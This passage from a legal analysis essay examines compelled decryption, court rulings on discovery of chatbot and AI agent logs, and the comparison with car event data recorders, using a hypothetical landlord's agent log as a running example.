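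An exception applies when the government already knows those facts, which makes them a "foregone conclusion". The Supreme Court used it in *Fisher v. United States* (1976) to require taxpayers to produce papers that their accountants had prepared. The tax authorities already knew from the accountants that the papers existed and that the taxpayers had them.

Judges often compare encrypted devices to safes. On this comparison, the government may force a suspect to surrender the key to a strongbox, which is only an object, but not to reveal the combination of a wall safe, which is in his mind. Most American courts that have considered the question treat a passcode like the combination. They disagree about when the exception applies:

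- New Jersey's Supreme Court looks at the passcode. In *State v. Andrews* (2020), it allowed the state to compel disclosure with a valid warrant if it knew whose phone it was. EPIC's *New Jersey Supreme Court Finds Passcode Disclosure Testimonial* (2020) notes that the court stressed how narrow the search was.
- The federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia looks at the files. It held in 2012 that the government must show with "reasonable particularity" that they exist and that the suspect can open them. Indiana's Supreme Court also protected a suspect in 2020, finding that the state was "fishing for incriminating evidence", according to the digital rights group EFF.
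- Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2019 that the exception doesn't apply to passcodes at all. Utah's reached a similar result in *State v. Valdez* (2023), where police had asked a suspect to tell them his passcode.

The law professor Orin Kerr discusses the Utah case in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is Compelled Decryption Heading to the Supreme Court?* He distinguishes telling police a passcode, which is plainly a statement, from entering it oneself, which is closer to producing a document. A court could therefore protect the landlord from one order but not the other.

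Fingerprint locks may offer less protection. In *United States v. Payne* (2024), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that police didn't compel testimony when they grabbed a man's thumb and pressed it to his phone. In *United States v. Brown* (2025), the appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that an agent had unlawfully compelled testimony by ordering a suspect to open his phone, which he did with his thumb. By obeying, he revealed that he controlled the phone and knew how to unlock it. Arnold & Porter's *When Your Fingers Do the Talking* (2025) explains that the Washington court considered the rulings consistent because only the second man had unlocked the phone himself.

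A tamper-evident log could weaken the landlord's objection in places where courts apply the foregone-conclusion test to the files. If a prosecutor obtained the readable metadata from her provider, it would show that the log contained an email search and a message on a particular night. The hashes would confirm that whatever she decrypted was genuine. The prosecutor could then argue that the existence and authenticity of those entries were foregone conclusions. A judge might still find the request too vague, since the metadata wouldn't show what she had written.

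Kerr's essay *Compelled Decryption and the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination* argues that strong encryption has already shifted power from the state to citizens. Where the law is unclear, he wants judges to avoid readings that would shift it dramatically further against the public interest in investigating crime. The defence lawyers' association NACDL disagrees and wants the exception confined to cases where police already know which files they will find. But NACDL's *Compelled Decryption Primer* (2025) notes that police can probably break into a device without the owner's help in most circumstances. If that is right, encryption has taken less power from the police than Kerr fears, and a log on the landlord's phone is less protected than she may expect.

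Even where the privilege applies, the government can grant immunity and then compel testimony. The privilege is personal, so the provider can't invoke the landlord's privilege to withhold a key, and a company that uses an agent has no privilege for its records. If a court validly orders the landlord to decrypt and she refuses, it can punish her for contempt.

European human rights law is less protective. French law makes it a crime to withhold the key to an encrypted device that a person may have used in an offence. In *Minteh v. France*, a French court had convicted a man suspected of drug dealing for refusing to give police the codes to his phones. Fair Trials' *The Right to Silence in the Age of Smartphones* explains that the European Court of Human Rights declared his complaint inadmissible in May 2026. The Court reasoned that the data police wanted was on phones they had already seized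 and existed independently of his will. It added that police could have obtained the data by technical means.

Verfassungsblog's *Compelled Decryption of a Mobile Phone* (2026) criticises this reasoning because the code existed only in the man's mind, and nobody had shown that police could open those phones. The reasoning would also weaken the right each time forensic tools improved. The criticism is persuasive, but the decision stands, and a French prosecutor could use it against a landlord who refused to open her agent's log.

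### Orders in civil cases

A judge can order the landlord to produce the relevant entries in readable form, so the tenant doesn't need to break the encryption or learn the passcode. Rule 34 covers electronic data that becomes available "after translation by the responding party into a reasonably usable form", and decryption fits that description.

She could invoke the Fifth Amendment in a civil case only if producing the entries might incriminate her, which is unlikely in an ordinary deposit dispute. Even then, a federal civil court may draw an unfavourable conclusion from her silence, which a jury in a criminal trial is not allowed to do.

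If she destroyed the key, a judge would probably treat it as destroying the log and impose the usual sanctions if her aim was to keep evidence from the tenant. Wiping a device in front of investigators can also lead to criminal charges. US prosecutors have accused an Atlanta man of giving border agents a passcode that erased his phone, according to SC Media's *Man charged for using phone's 'duress' password to wipe data* (2026). He is fighting the charge, and his lawyers argue that the seizure was unlawful.

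Encryption can still make civil disclosure narrower and more reliable. The landlord could produce the five entries about the deposit and keep the rest encrypted. She would include their Merkle proofs so the tenant could check that she hadn't rewritten them. If she produced only the email search, the approval and the message, the tenant could see from the sequence numbers that entries were missing and ask the judge to order her to produce those too.

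### Notice and oversight

The biggest change for the user is that outsiders have to come to her for the log. If the provider holds the keys, police can get a readable log from the company, and a US court can bar it from telling her for a time. If only she holds them, police usually have to seize her device or demand her help, so she learns of the investigation and can get legal advice. The main exceptions are covert hacking and secret orders to the provider. Encryption changes much less for the tenant, who in most cases already had to get the log from her.

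A log that only the user can open does not hide copies held elsewhere, such as the message in his inbox. In the deposit case, it mainly protects the instruction and the reasoning trace.

User-held keys also make it harder to find faults that affect many people. The regulator investigating misread dates could verify thousands of logs but not read them, so it would have to ask each user to open the relevant entries. Landlords whose agents had made an innocent mistake might agree, but those who had asked for a pretext would have good reason to refuse.

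## What courts have done with users' chat logs

How exposed the landlord already is determines whether she needs encryption, a new rule of evidence or neither. The main rulings so far concern conversations with chatbots, not agents' activity logs, and they come from trial courts, whose decisions don't bind other judges. They still give a fair idea of how a court would treat her instruction to an agent, since it is much like a prompt to a chatbot.

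### A defendant who consulted Claude

In 2025 Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. He used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on what prosecutors might charge and how he could respond. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he later shared the contents with them. FBI agents arrested him in November and searched his home under a warrant. The material they seized included about 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude. The prosecutors agreed not to read them until a judge had ruled.

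In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff rejected both protections Heppner claimed. He held that attorney-client privilege did not apply, mainly because Claude is not an attorney. He found it harder to say whether Heppner had used Claude to seek legal advice, because Heppner had meant to discuss the resulting reports with his lawyers. But the lawyers had not told him to use Claude, so Rakoff considered whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it wasn't a lawyer and recommended finding one. Rakoff also held that the reports did not become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers.

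Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which lets a litigant withhold material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff read the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the reports, and they conceded that the reports did not reflect their strategy at the time. Rakoff wrote that he disagreed with a 2021 decision by another judge of the same court, which held that a litigant's own preparations can qualify even if no lawyer directed them. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026), called this part of Rakoff's ruling surprising.

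The opinion suggests, without holding, that privilege might apply when people use AI on their lawyers' instructions. Rakoff wrote that Claude might then "arguably" have worked like a trained professional who assists a lawyer. Privilege can cover such helpers under *Kovel*, the precedent that Roth and Wexler rely on. The opinion doesn't settle how closely the lawyer would have to direct the work. Heppner was convicted in May 2026 of securities fraud, wire fraud and other charges, and he can challenge the privilege ruling if he appeals.

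### People who act as their own lawyers

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision from the bench, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti, a federal judge in Michigan, reached nearly the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026). Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco in an employment dispute without a lawyer, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti refused, first because the company had filed its motion eighteen days after the deadline for gathering evidence. His reasoning about AI is therefore an alternative ground and weaker as a precedent. He considered the material irrelevant, or at best not worth the burden, and protected as work product in any case. The company argued that Warner had given up the protection by typing her thoughts into ChatGPT. Patti disagreed, writing that AI programs are "tools, not persons" and that a litigant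 loses work product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one.

Archie Morgan, who was suing his former employer in Colorado for discrimination, also represented himself. He appeared to have put documents the company had marked confidential into an AI tool, and the company wanted to know which tool. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell held that a self-represented litigant's work with AI can be work product. She rejected the idea that people lose all privacy when a company stores their words, pointing out that the same logic would apply to everyone with a Gmail account.

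Dominguez Braswell still ordered Morgan to name the tool within ten days, because he had not shown that its name would reveal his strategy. She also barred both sides from entering confidential documents into an AI system unless the provider's contract forbids training on them, restricts disclosure and allows deletion. She acknowledged that this rules out most free and cheap tools, and that litigants without a lawyer can rarely afford the accounts that qualify.

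In a New York business dispute, *Assini v Hayward* (2026), the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI directly for the prompts, uploads and outputs that John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer, had used to write court papers, along with any that mentioned the plaintiffs or the case. Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed the subpoena in June, following the Colorado ruling. Under New York law, an opponent can overcome the protection she applied by showing a substantial need for the material and no way to obtain the equivalent without undue hardship. Fischer did not discuss the Stored Communications Act, which might also have blocked the subpoena. She warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation.

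The day before, a Texas Business Court judge had protected a litigant's ChatGPT conversations in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. He too found that using ChatGPT did not waive the protection, according to the law firm Jones Walker. New England Biz Law Update (2026) describes several recent rulings in which courts reached the same conclusion about people who represent themselves.

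Dominguez Braswell gave two reasons why *Heppner* did not prevent her ruling. First, Heppner's case was criminal, whereas the federal rule for civil cases expressly covers material prepared "by or for another party", not only by lawyers. Second, Heppner had lawyers but acted without them, while someone who represents herself is both client and advocate. A rule for criminal cases shields some of a defendant's own papers, but Rakoff held that it limits only what prosecutors can request in the exchange of evidence before trial. It therefore did not protect Heppner's papers, which the FBI had taken under a warrant.

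These distinctions explain the different outcomes. The National Law Review adds that *Heppner* depended on Anthropic's consumer terms and on Heppner's acting without a lawyer's direction, and might have gone the other way if either had been different. The judges also disagree on the more basic question of whether users can expect confidentiality. Rakoff thought Heppner could have no reasonable expectation of it in what he typed into Claude, while Dominguez Braswell thought it "entirely reasonable" for a litigant to expect some. Only an appeals court can settle that question for the lower courts bound by its rulings. In June, another fraud defendant in Rakoff's courthouse asked a judge to quash a subpoena to OpenAI on grounds of privilege, as Lee (2026) reports in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*.

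None of this protects the landlord's first instruction, because she was assigning an errand, not preparing for a lawsuit. Many civil judges would protect what she told her agent after the tenant sued, especially if she had no lawyer.

### Twenty million conversations between strangers and ChatGPT

Unlike Heppner, Warner, Morgan and Recchio, who were parties to their cases and could object, the users in the copyright litigation against OpenAI are not parties to it. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Authors Guild and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 for training its models on their work, and that a dozen similar cases came together before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025. The newspapers want to inspect how people use ChatGPT to produce text that the newspapers say infringes their copyright, so they need the conversations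 of people who have nothing to do with the dispute.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting ChatGPT logs. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* (Belanger, 2025) reports that the order had no end date and covered even chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. OpenAI objected that it would have to abandon long-standing privacy norms, but District Judge Sidney Stein immediately rejected this objection. The order ended that autumn, and OpenAI resumed its normal deletion schedule for new chats but kept some older chats that it had already set aside.

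A short retention period therefore protects users less than it seems to. Unlike the landlord's provider, OpenAI was a party to the case, so the duty to preserve records applied to it directly. It had to keep conversations that users deleted that summer, even though those users had no part in the dispute.

The next dispute was over whether OpenAI had to give logs to the newspapers. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce 20 million logs with identifying details removed. The logs were a random sample of conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded those of business customers, education customers and developers using OpenAI's programming interface, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample also excluded deleted and temporary chats. Wang refused to reconsider in December,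 as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), and Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026.

OpenAI's main objection was that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would mean that fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million were relevant. It offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected this offer. Even if OpenAI's search could be trusted, there is a good reason to reject it, because measuring how often ChatGPT reproduces newspaper articles requires counting the conversations in which it doesn't. But that reason supports letting an independent expert count them at least as much as it supports giving them to OpenAI's opponents.

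The privacy objection failed as well. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped telephone calls, but Stein answered that ChatGPT's users, unlike the people on those calls, had "voluntarily submitted" their messages to the company, according to Jones Walker. Five months later, the government lost with a similar argument in *Chatrie*, but that ruling doesn't govern what one company must give another in a lawsuit. Six weeks after the January order, Rakoff quoted it against a named individual, Heppner, as authority that users lack substantial privacy interests in such conversations.

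*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* quotes a filing in which OpenAI described its users as "absent third parties" with no chance to defend their information. The company had its own reasons to resist handing over the logs, but the description is accurate. The safeguards were the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting who could see the logs and why. These are probably adequate for most users, since the newspapers aren't trying to sue them. They are less adequate for someone who has told ChatGPT about her illness, employer and small town in one conversation, because a reader who knows her could recognise her without a name.

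The newspapers also sought logs from Microsoft's Copilot assistant and asked about deleted ChatGPT conversations, according to Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to provide tens of millions of logs and an executive's personal journal, Schliep (2026) reported in *OpenAI Must Produce Chat Logs, Exec Diary In Copyright MDL*. Those logs may include the original 20 million. Stein had still not decided the underlying copyright question in November, when he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

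### Chats that show what someone intended

The Delaware case *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton* resembles the deposit dispute, but with far more money at stake. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough. The contract left the studio's leaders in control and allowed Krafton to dismiss them only for cause. In spring 2025, Krafton forecast that the studio's next game would trigger a payment of about $192 million, and its chief executive, Changhan Kim, asked ChatGPT about ways to avoid paying it.

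ChatGPT's first answer was that the payment would be "difficult to cancel". At its suggestion, Kim formed a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal or take over the studio. A later answer set out a strategy that included locking down the studio's access to the platform where it sold its games. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (2026), Vice Chancellor Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. Krafton then dismissed the studio's three leaders for planning to release the game too early, but by trial it was giving other reasons. In March 2026 Will ruled that those reasons were pretexts and reinstated the studio's chief executive. She left damages for a later phase.

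Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs. He said he had removed chats containing confidential company information, according to PC Gamer's *After Krafton denied its CEO consulted with ChatGPT*. The deletion did not keep the advice out of court, because he had sent some of ChatGPT's answers to colleagues, and Will could quote those messages. She also had messages in which Kim complained about the contract and feared looking like a "pushover". The studio's former owners might well have won without the ChatGPT material. The tenant has no such messages, because his landlord involved no colleagues, so the instruction could decide his case.

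Logs can also show what a litigant did with other evidence. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, Washington Post, 2026) describes a Michigan case in which a company sued a tyre salesman who had left for a rival. To show openness, the salesman's lawyer offered a complete search of his devices. The search turned up questions he had asked ChatGPT after the case began about whether Yahoo could still retrieve an email he had deleted a year earlier, and whether it could do so under a court-ordered subpoena. The company accused him of tampering with evidence. In August 2026 the judge found "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally withheld information and ordered him to pay some of the company's legal fees. Questions like his come close to proving the intent that Rule 37(e) requires for its heaviest sanctions.

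The chat logs of a boy identified in court papers as R.K.C. had much less to do with anyone's wrongdoing. He had sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their apps had left him with an addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT logs and put them into the public record. In one from October 2024, he asks what his father meant by asking what would make him happy if a million-dollar settlement didn't. By late July 2026, he had settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta. One of his lawyers told Waldvogel and De Vynck that the logs had no bearing on how the case ended.

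A defendant is entitled to test a plaintiff's claim about his mental health, but the defence could have tested R.K.C.'s claim while keeping his ChatGPT messages under seal. He was fifteen or younger when he wrote them. His case is a stronger argument than anything in the landlord's log for reviewing chat logs privately, as is done with cockpit recordings.

### How often logs reach a court

The *Washington Post* searched public records and local news and found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. Waldvogel and De Vynck explain that the true number must be higher because neither the police nor the parties to a civil case have to present all their evidence in court. A lawyer who finds a damaging chat may use it to get a better settlement and never file it. Local news also covers few civil disputes.

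OpenAI reported disclosing data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. The number of demands rose steeply again in the first half of 2026. These figures exclude chats that police read on a suspect's own phone, which may be the more common way to get them. Michael Price, a lawyer at the defence lawyers' association NACDL, told the *Post* that most people agree when police ask to search their phones. The student who asked ChatGPT about smashing windshields had agreed to a search, according to the police. He later pleaded guilty to felony property damage and received five years of probation.

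Even if the *Post* missed 99 cases for each one it found, the total would be tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots. But the people for whom the rules matter are those already in a lawsuit or under investigation. For them, the cases suggest that an opponent who knows about relevant logs and asks in time will often get them, unless the user wrote them to prepare for the case.

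Sometimes the provider goes to the authorities first. In May 2026 OpenAI told the FBI about a user in Florida who had spent months describing to ChatGPT how he would rape and murder his former girlfriend. Police found that he had also been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August to charges based on both sets of messages and received eight years of probation. OpenAI also alerted the FBI to a man in Brazil who had told ChatGPT that he wanted to hire a hit man to kill several people, including his eight-year-old son, and the Brazilian authorities arrested him. OpenAI's staff review conversations that its software flags as dangerous, and the company reports a user if the reviewers see "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It would not tell Waldvogel and De Vynck how many users it has reported to the police.

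Few people would want to prevent such reports. The public criticism of OpenAI has been harshest over a case in which it stayed silent.

### The Tumbler Ridge order

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police, and she had opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the province are suing OpenAI and Sam Altman in California. OpenAI asked the court to keep the killer's chat logs sealed.

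On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court for the Northern District of California refused to let OpenAI keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations secret, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). A party seeking secrecy for such documents must give specific and compelling reasons, and she found that OpenAI had not. News reports had already revealed many of the conversations. The Canadian police had not asked for secrecy, and British Columbia opposed it. Corley ordered that the logs be released on 8 December, except for passages about making weapons and explosives, which the parties may ask to keep under seal. She declined to remove sexual content because a central issue in the case is how ChatGPT responded to someone who presented herself as a troubled minor. No appeal had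 been reported by 5 December.

OpenAI had also invoked the Stored Communications Act, but Corley found that it had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The finding matters because the Act is the main obstacle to the tenant getting logs from the landlord's provider. But the finding is narrow. Corley did not hold that the Act can never cover a chatbot, and another judge could hear better arguments and decide the other way. The dispute was also about public access to documents already before the court, not about a subpoena to a company outside the case. The user was dead, and nobody had asserted a privacy interest on her behalf.

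If courts held that the Act doesn't apply, the tenant could subpoena the provider without going through the landlord. The landlord would have to learn of the subpoena and object, as Recchio did in New York. Police could also get logs more easily, because users would have only the Fourth Amendment to protect them, and how far it does so is unsettled.

The case also supports Robbins's worry that secrecy would protect AI companies. The user's words are evidence against OpenAI, and OpenAI asked for the seal, although it relied on existing law instead of a new privilege.

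### From chats to agents

An agent's log will usually get less protection as work product than a litigant's chats with a chatbot. Patti protected Warner's "thought process", which she had put into words for her lawsuit. Most of what an agent records comes from tasks people give it before any dispute begins, and its tool calls record its own actions rather than the user's thinking. An agent can also lose the protection by sending material to an opponent, which a chatbot rarely does. Under the Michigan and Colorado rulings, typing a legal strategy into a chatbot doesn't disclose it to an opponent, but the landlord's agent would disclose her notes on the case if it attached them to an email to the tenant.

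The most worrying passage for people who use agents may be a footnote in *Heppner*. Heppner's lawyers argued that some of his prompts repeated what they had told him in confidence. Rakoff replied that Heppner had given up any privilege in that information by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, just as if he had shared it with anyone else. A chatbot user has to type or paste in a lawyer's advice to share it this way, but an agent with access to a mailbox may read a lawyer's letters while looking for a repair quote, without the user noticing. Treating that as a waiver would be harsh, and a judge could avoid doing so by drawing on Dominguez Braswell's comparison with Gmail, since an email host holds the same letters. Until an appeals court rules, a cautious user would keep her lawyer's letters where the agent can't reach them.

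Identifying details will also be harder to remove from agents' logs than from the 20 million ChatGPT logs. Those were conversations, and many people never mention a name in a conversation. An agent's log is full of addresses, order numbers, calendar entries and other people's emails, and deleting them all would leave little to analyse. The tenant never used the landlord's agent, but his name and address appear in its log. If the provider were sued over its agents' mistakes and a judge ordered it to hand over a sample of their logs, the sample would include people like him.

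An agent's log can be stronger proof of intent than anything in these cases. In *Krafton*, the former owners had to use messages between executives and three days of trial to connect ChatGPT's advice with what the company later did. The landlord's log would show her instruction, the search that followed and the claim that went out, with the time of each. Whether the law treats sending that claim as her act or the software's is a separate question, which an appeals court has taken up in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

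## What happened when cars began to record their drivers

One way to protect the landlord without destroying her agent's log would be to make the log her legal property. American car owners already have a similar right. Nearly every new car contains an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of driving data around a crash. Since 2015, federal law has made that data the property of the car's owner, but prosecutors, insurers and injured people still use it in court.

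Many cars also continuously send driving and location data to the manufacturer or an insurer, a practice called telematics. Telematics data is more like an agent's log than crash recorder data is, because a company holds it and it covers ordinary driving as well as accidents.

### What a crash recorder stores

The recorder is usually part of the computer that controls the airbags. While the car is moving, the computer holds the last few seconds of data in temporary memory and keeps overwriting them. It saves them only when something like a crash happens. Under US regulations (49 CFR Part 563), the trigger is generally a change in speed of at least 8 kilometres an hour within 150 milliseconds, or the firing of an airbag. Once an airbag has fired, later events can't overwrite the saved data.

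Part 563 requires recorders to capture at least 15 items, including speed, braking, accelerator position and whether the driver wore a seat belt. It doesn't require anything that identifies the driver, and its definition of recorder data excludes sound and video.

In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, issued a rule that will extend the saved period from 5 seconds to 20. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), recorders will also have to take ten readings a second instead of two. Each crash will then leave about 200 readings of the car's speed instead of about ten. NHTSA expects 20 seconds to cover up to 95% of the stages of crossing an intersection, including rolling through a stop sign or running a red light. Both safety researchers and people suing the driver can use this information.

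NHTSA has postponed the rule, which was due to apply from September 2027. *Event Data Recorders* (2026), published in May, requires each large manufacturer to comply in 25% of its recorder-equipped vehicles from 1 September 2028. The share rises by 25 percentage points a year to 100% on 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032.

One reason for the delay is that Part 563 doesn't require cars to have recorders. It only sets standards for the recorders that manufacturers choose to install, and the industry warned that some companies might switch theirs off if they couldn't redesign them in time. NHTSA took the warning seriously, even though it estimated that the upgrade would cost between $0.87 and $2.20 per car. A rule that applied only to agent providers that keep logs could likewise give them a reason to stop. NHTSA also admitted that it couldn't estimate how many lives the extra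 data would save, although it still expects the data to improve crash investigations and safety standards.

### What the owner owns

Congress passed the Driver Privacy Act in 2015. It makes recorder data the property of the car's owner, or of the lessee if the car is leased, and forbids anyone else to access the data without one of five justifications. The National Law Review lists them:

- A court or an administrative authority has authorised it, subject to the usual standards for evidence.
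- The owner or lessee has consented in writing, electronically or in a recorded conversation.
- Federal law authorises an investigation or inspection that needs the data.
- Emergency crews need the data to give medical care after a crash.
- Researchers need the data for traffic safety and don't disclose the owner's identity.

The first exception covers most situations in which an owner would want protection. A budget estimate in the US *Senate Report 114-147* described the bill as setting "broad conditions" for access by others, including for judicial proceedings. State laws often make the same exception more explicit. Utah law, for example, allows the release of recorder data that is subject to discovery in a criminal prosecution or a civil claim arising from a motor accident.

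Consent offers less protection than it seems to. The law firm Hirst Applegate points out that the Act requires the permission of "an owner", who need not be the person who owned the car when it crashed. An insurer that pays out on a wrecked car often takes over the wreck, and could then argue that it is an owner and can give the permission itself. The Act also doesn't require courts to exclude data obtained in breach of it.

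A similar law could make things worse for the landlord in a civil case. Under the legal-right test for control, the tenant can get the full reasoning trace through her only if she has a right to obtain it. If a statute declared the trace her property and let her collect it, the tenant would no longer have to argue that she has that right, and a judge could order her to obtain it.

Owning the data helps against people who have neither a court order nor the owner's consent, such as a repair shop that wants to sell it or a curious insurer. It might also help against the police, but American courts have disagreed about that.

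### Three fatal crashes

The leading cases on police downloads of car recorders all began with a death. *Automobile Data Recorders and the Future of the Fourth Amendment* (Harper, 2020) notes that state courts split on whether police conduct a search when they download this data. If they do, the Fourth Amendment normally requires a warrant.

In February 2008, Elva Diaz left a bar in Corona, California, refused to let her boyfriend drive, and crossed two sets of double yellow lines into oncoming traffic. She hit a car driven by 18-year-old Rachel Elliott, who died. More than a year later, police investigators cut through the carpet under the driver's seat of Diaz's impounded truck and downloaded the recorder's data without a warrant. The data showed that she was driving at 84 miles an hour five seconds before the impact, where the limit was 50. One second before, she was still driving at 76,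 with the accelerator almost fully pressed.

In *The People v. Elva Diaz* (2013), the California Court of Appeal upheld Diaz's conviction. It reasoned that a driver on a public road exposes her speed to anyone with a radar gun, and that her brake lights show when she brakes. The recorder had "merely captured information defendant knowingly exposed to the public". The court also treated the truck as the instrument of the crime, which police could examine for data as they could for bloodstains. It added that even if the download had been unlawful, the other evidence against her was overwhelming.

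Diaz had also relied on a California statute that requires the owner's consent or a court order for most downloads. The statute covered only vehicles built in or after July 2004, and hers was a 2002 model. The court said even a breach wouldn't have changed the result, because the jury would have convicted her without the data.

Another California appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion two years earlier, in the case of a drunk driver who killed a pedestrian while driving at about 60 miles an hour. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *A California Privacy Right in Vehicle Data* (2011) described that ruling as the first of its kind in the state. A later order removed the ruling from the official reports, so it no longer counts as precedent.

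A Florida court rejected the reasoning in *Diaz*. Charles Worsham was driving when a high-speed crash killed his passenger in October 2013. Police downloaded the data from his car's recorder twelve days later and applied for a warrant four days after that. The application was denied because they had already done the search. In *State of Florida v. Charles Wiley Worsham, Jr* (2017), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal ruled, by two votes to one, that the prosecution couldn't use the data.

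The majority thought that recorders capture more than a bystander can see, such as steering input and the rate at which a car rotates. It also thought privacy was more reasonable to expect because extracting the data takes expensive equipment and interpreting it takes a specialist. It compared recorders to mobile phones, while accepting that a phone holds far more, and more personal, information. It also cited the Driver Privacy Act, saying that Congress had strengthened the expectation of privacy by making the data the owner's property. Ownership therefore helped Worsham, but the court treated it as supporting evidence and not as the basis of its decision.

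The Georgia case shows most clearly how a recorder can change the outcome of an investigation. In December 2014 a Corvette pulled out of a driveway in Henry County, and Victor Mobley's Dodge Charger hit it, killing both people in the Corvette. The first officers at the scene saw no sign that Mobley had been speeding and thought the Corvette's driver had probably caused the crash. Then an investigator plugged a device into the Charger's data port and found that Mobley had been driving at nearly 100 miles an hour moments before the collision. A judge convicted him of two vehicular homicides and sentenced him to 15 years, seven of them in prison.

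In *Mobley v. The State* (2019), the Supreme Court of Georgia reversed the decision to admit the data. It called the privacy question close and did not decide it. It relied on the older rule that police conduct a search when they physically intrude on someone's property to get information, as the investigator had done by getting into the car and connecting a device. Another officer obtained a warrant the next day, but the court refused to let it justify the earlier download because nobody had been pursuing a warrant at the time.

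Mobley's protection depended on timing. The court assumed that the police had sufficient grounds for a warrant before they read the recorder, so if they had waited a day, they could have used the same data against him. The court also warned that exceptions to the warrant requirement might apply to other crashes.

None of these rulings binds courts in other states, and their reasoning applies differently to an agent's log. Georgia's rule about physical intrusion would help the landlord if police plugged a device into her laptop, but not if they got the log from the provider's server, because nobody would have touched her property. In that case she would have to rely on a privacy argument like the one that succeeded in Florida, and on *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court's rulings on location records.

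### Europe's anonymous recorder

The European Union tried to solve the problem by regulating the recorder's design. Regulation 2019/2144 makes recorders compulsory and doesn't let drivers switch them off, but it requires a closed system that collects anonymised data. Authorities may receive the data only for "accident research and analysis", which includes approving vehicle parts. The recorder may not store the last four digits of the vehicle's identification number, which help identify the individual car.

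The European Commission then set detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022). Investigators must read the data through a port inside the car or directly from the recorder, not wirelessly. The data must not come with anything that links it to a person. The requirements have applied to new types of car since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024, with some transitional exceptions. Trucks and buses are following on a later schedule that ends in 2029, according to EUDARTS Group's *EDR in Europe*.

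These limits look much stricter than the American ones, and some of them could be applied to an agent's log. A researcher can use thousands of anonymous files to study how often cars brake too late. Ritsema van Eck and Vellinga (2022), in *The New Car Safety Rules of the GSR*, welcomed the restriction to accident research and thought it would keep insurers from getting the data. They also found the Regulation contradictory, since it calls for anonymised data but requires authorities to handle it under the GDPR, which doesn't apply to anonymous data.

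Anonymity is of little use after a particular crash, though, because an investigator who takes the recorder out of a wreck knows whose car it is, even if the file contains no name. Ritsema van Eck and Vellinga expected that the data could be useful to prosecutors and to the parties in civil cases. The wording of the Regulation leaves room for both uses. Reconstructing a fatal crash for a prosecutor is arguably accident analysis, and the restriction is about what authorities may receive. It doesn't expressly require a civil judge to ignore data that an owner or insurer has produced.

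Dutch police demand for recorder data was already strong before the new rules. *Dutch police to use car black box info in accident investigations* (DutchNews.nl, 2016) reported that seven of the country's ten police regions would start using recorders systematically, after officers in Rotterdam had used them 21 times in trials.

Insurers were also interested in the recordings, and at least one used them against its own customer. On a wet evening in January 2021, the driver of a Dodge Ram ran into the car in front of him and injured its driver. An accident analyst hired by the Ram's insurer read the recorder, which showed a speed of 120 kilometres an hour in a 50 zone. Letselschade Magazine's *Roekeloosheid in het verkeer* (2025) reports that the insurer handled the claim but accused its customer of recklessness, and that the court found he had been driving at 100 to 120.

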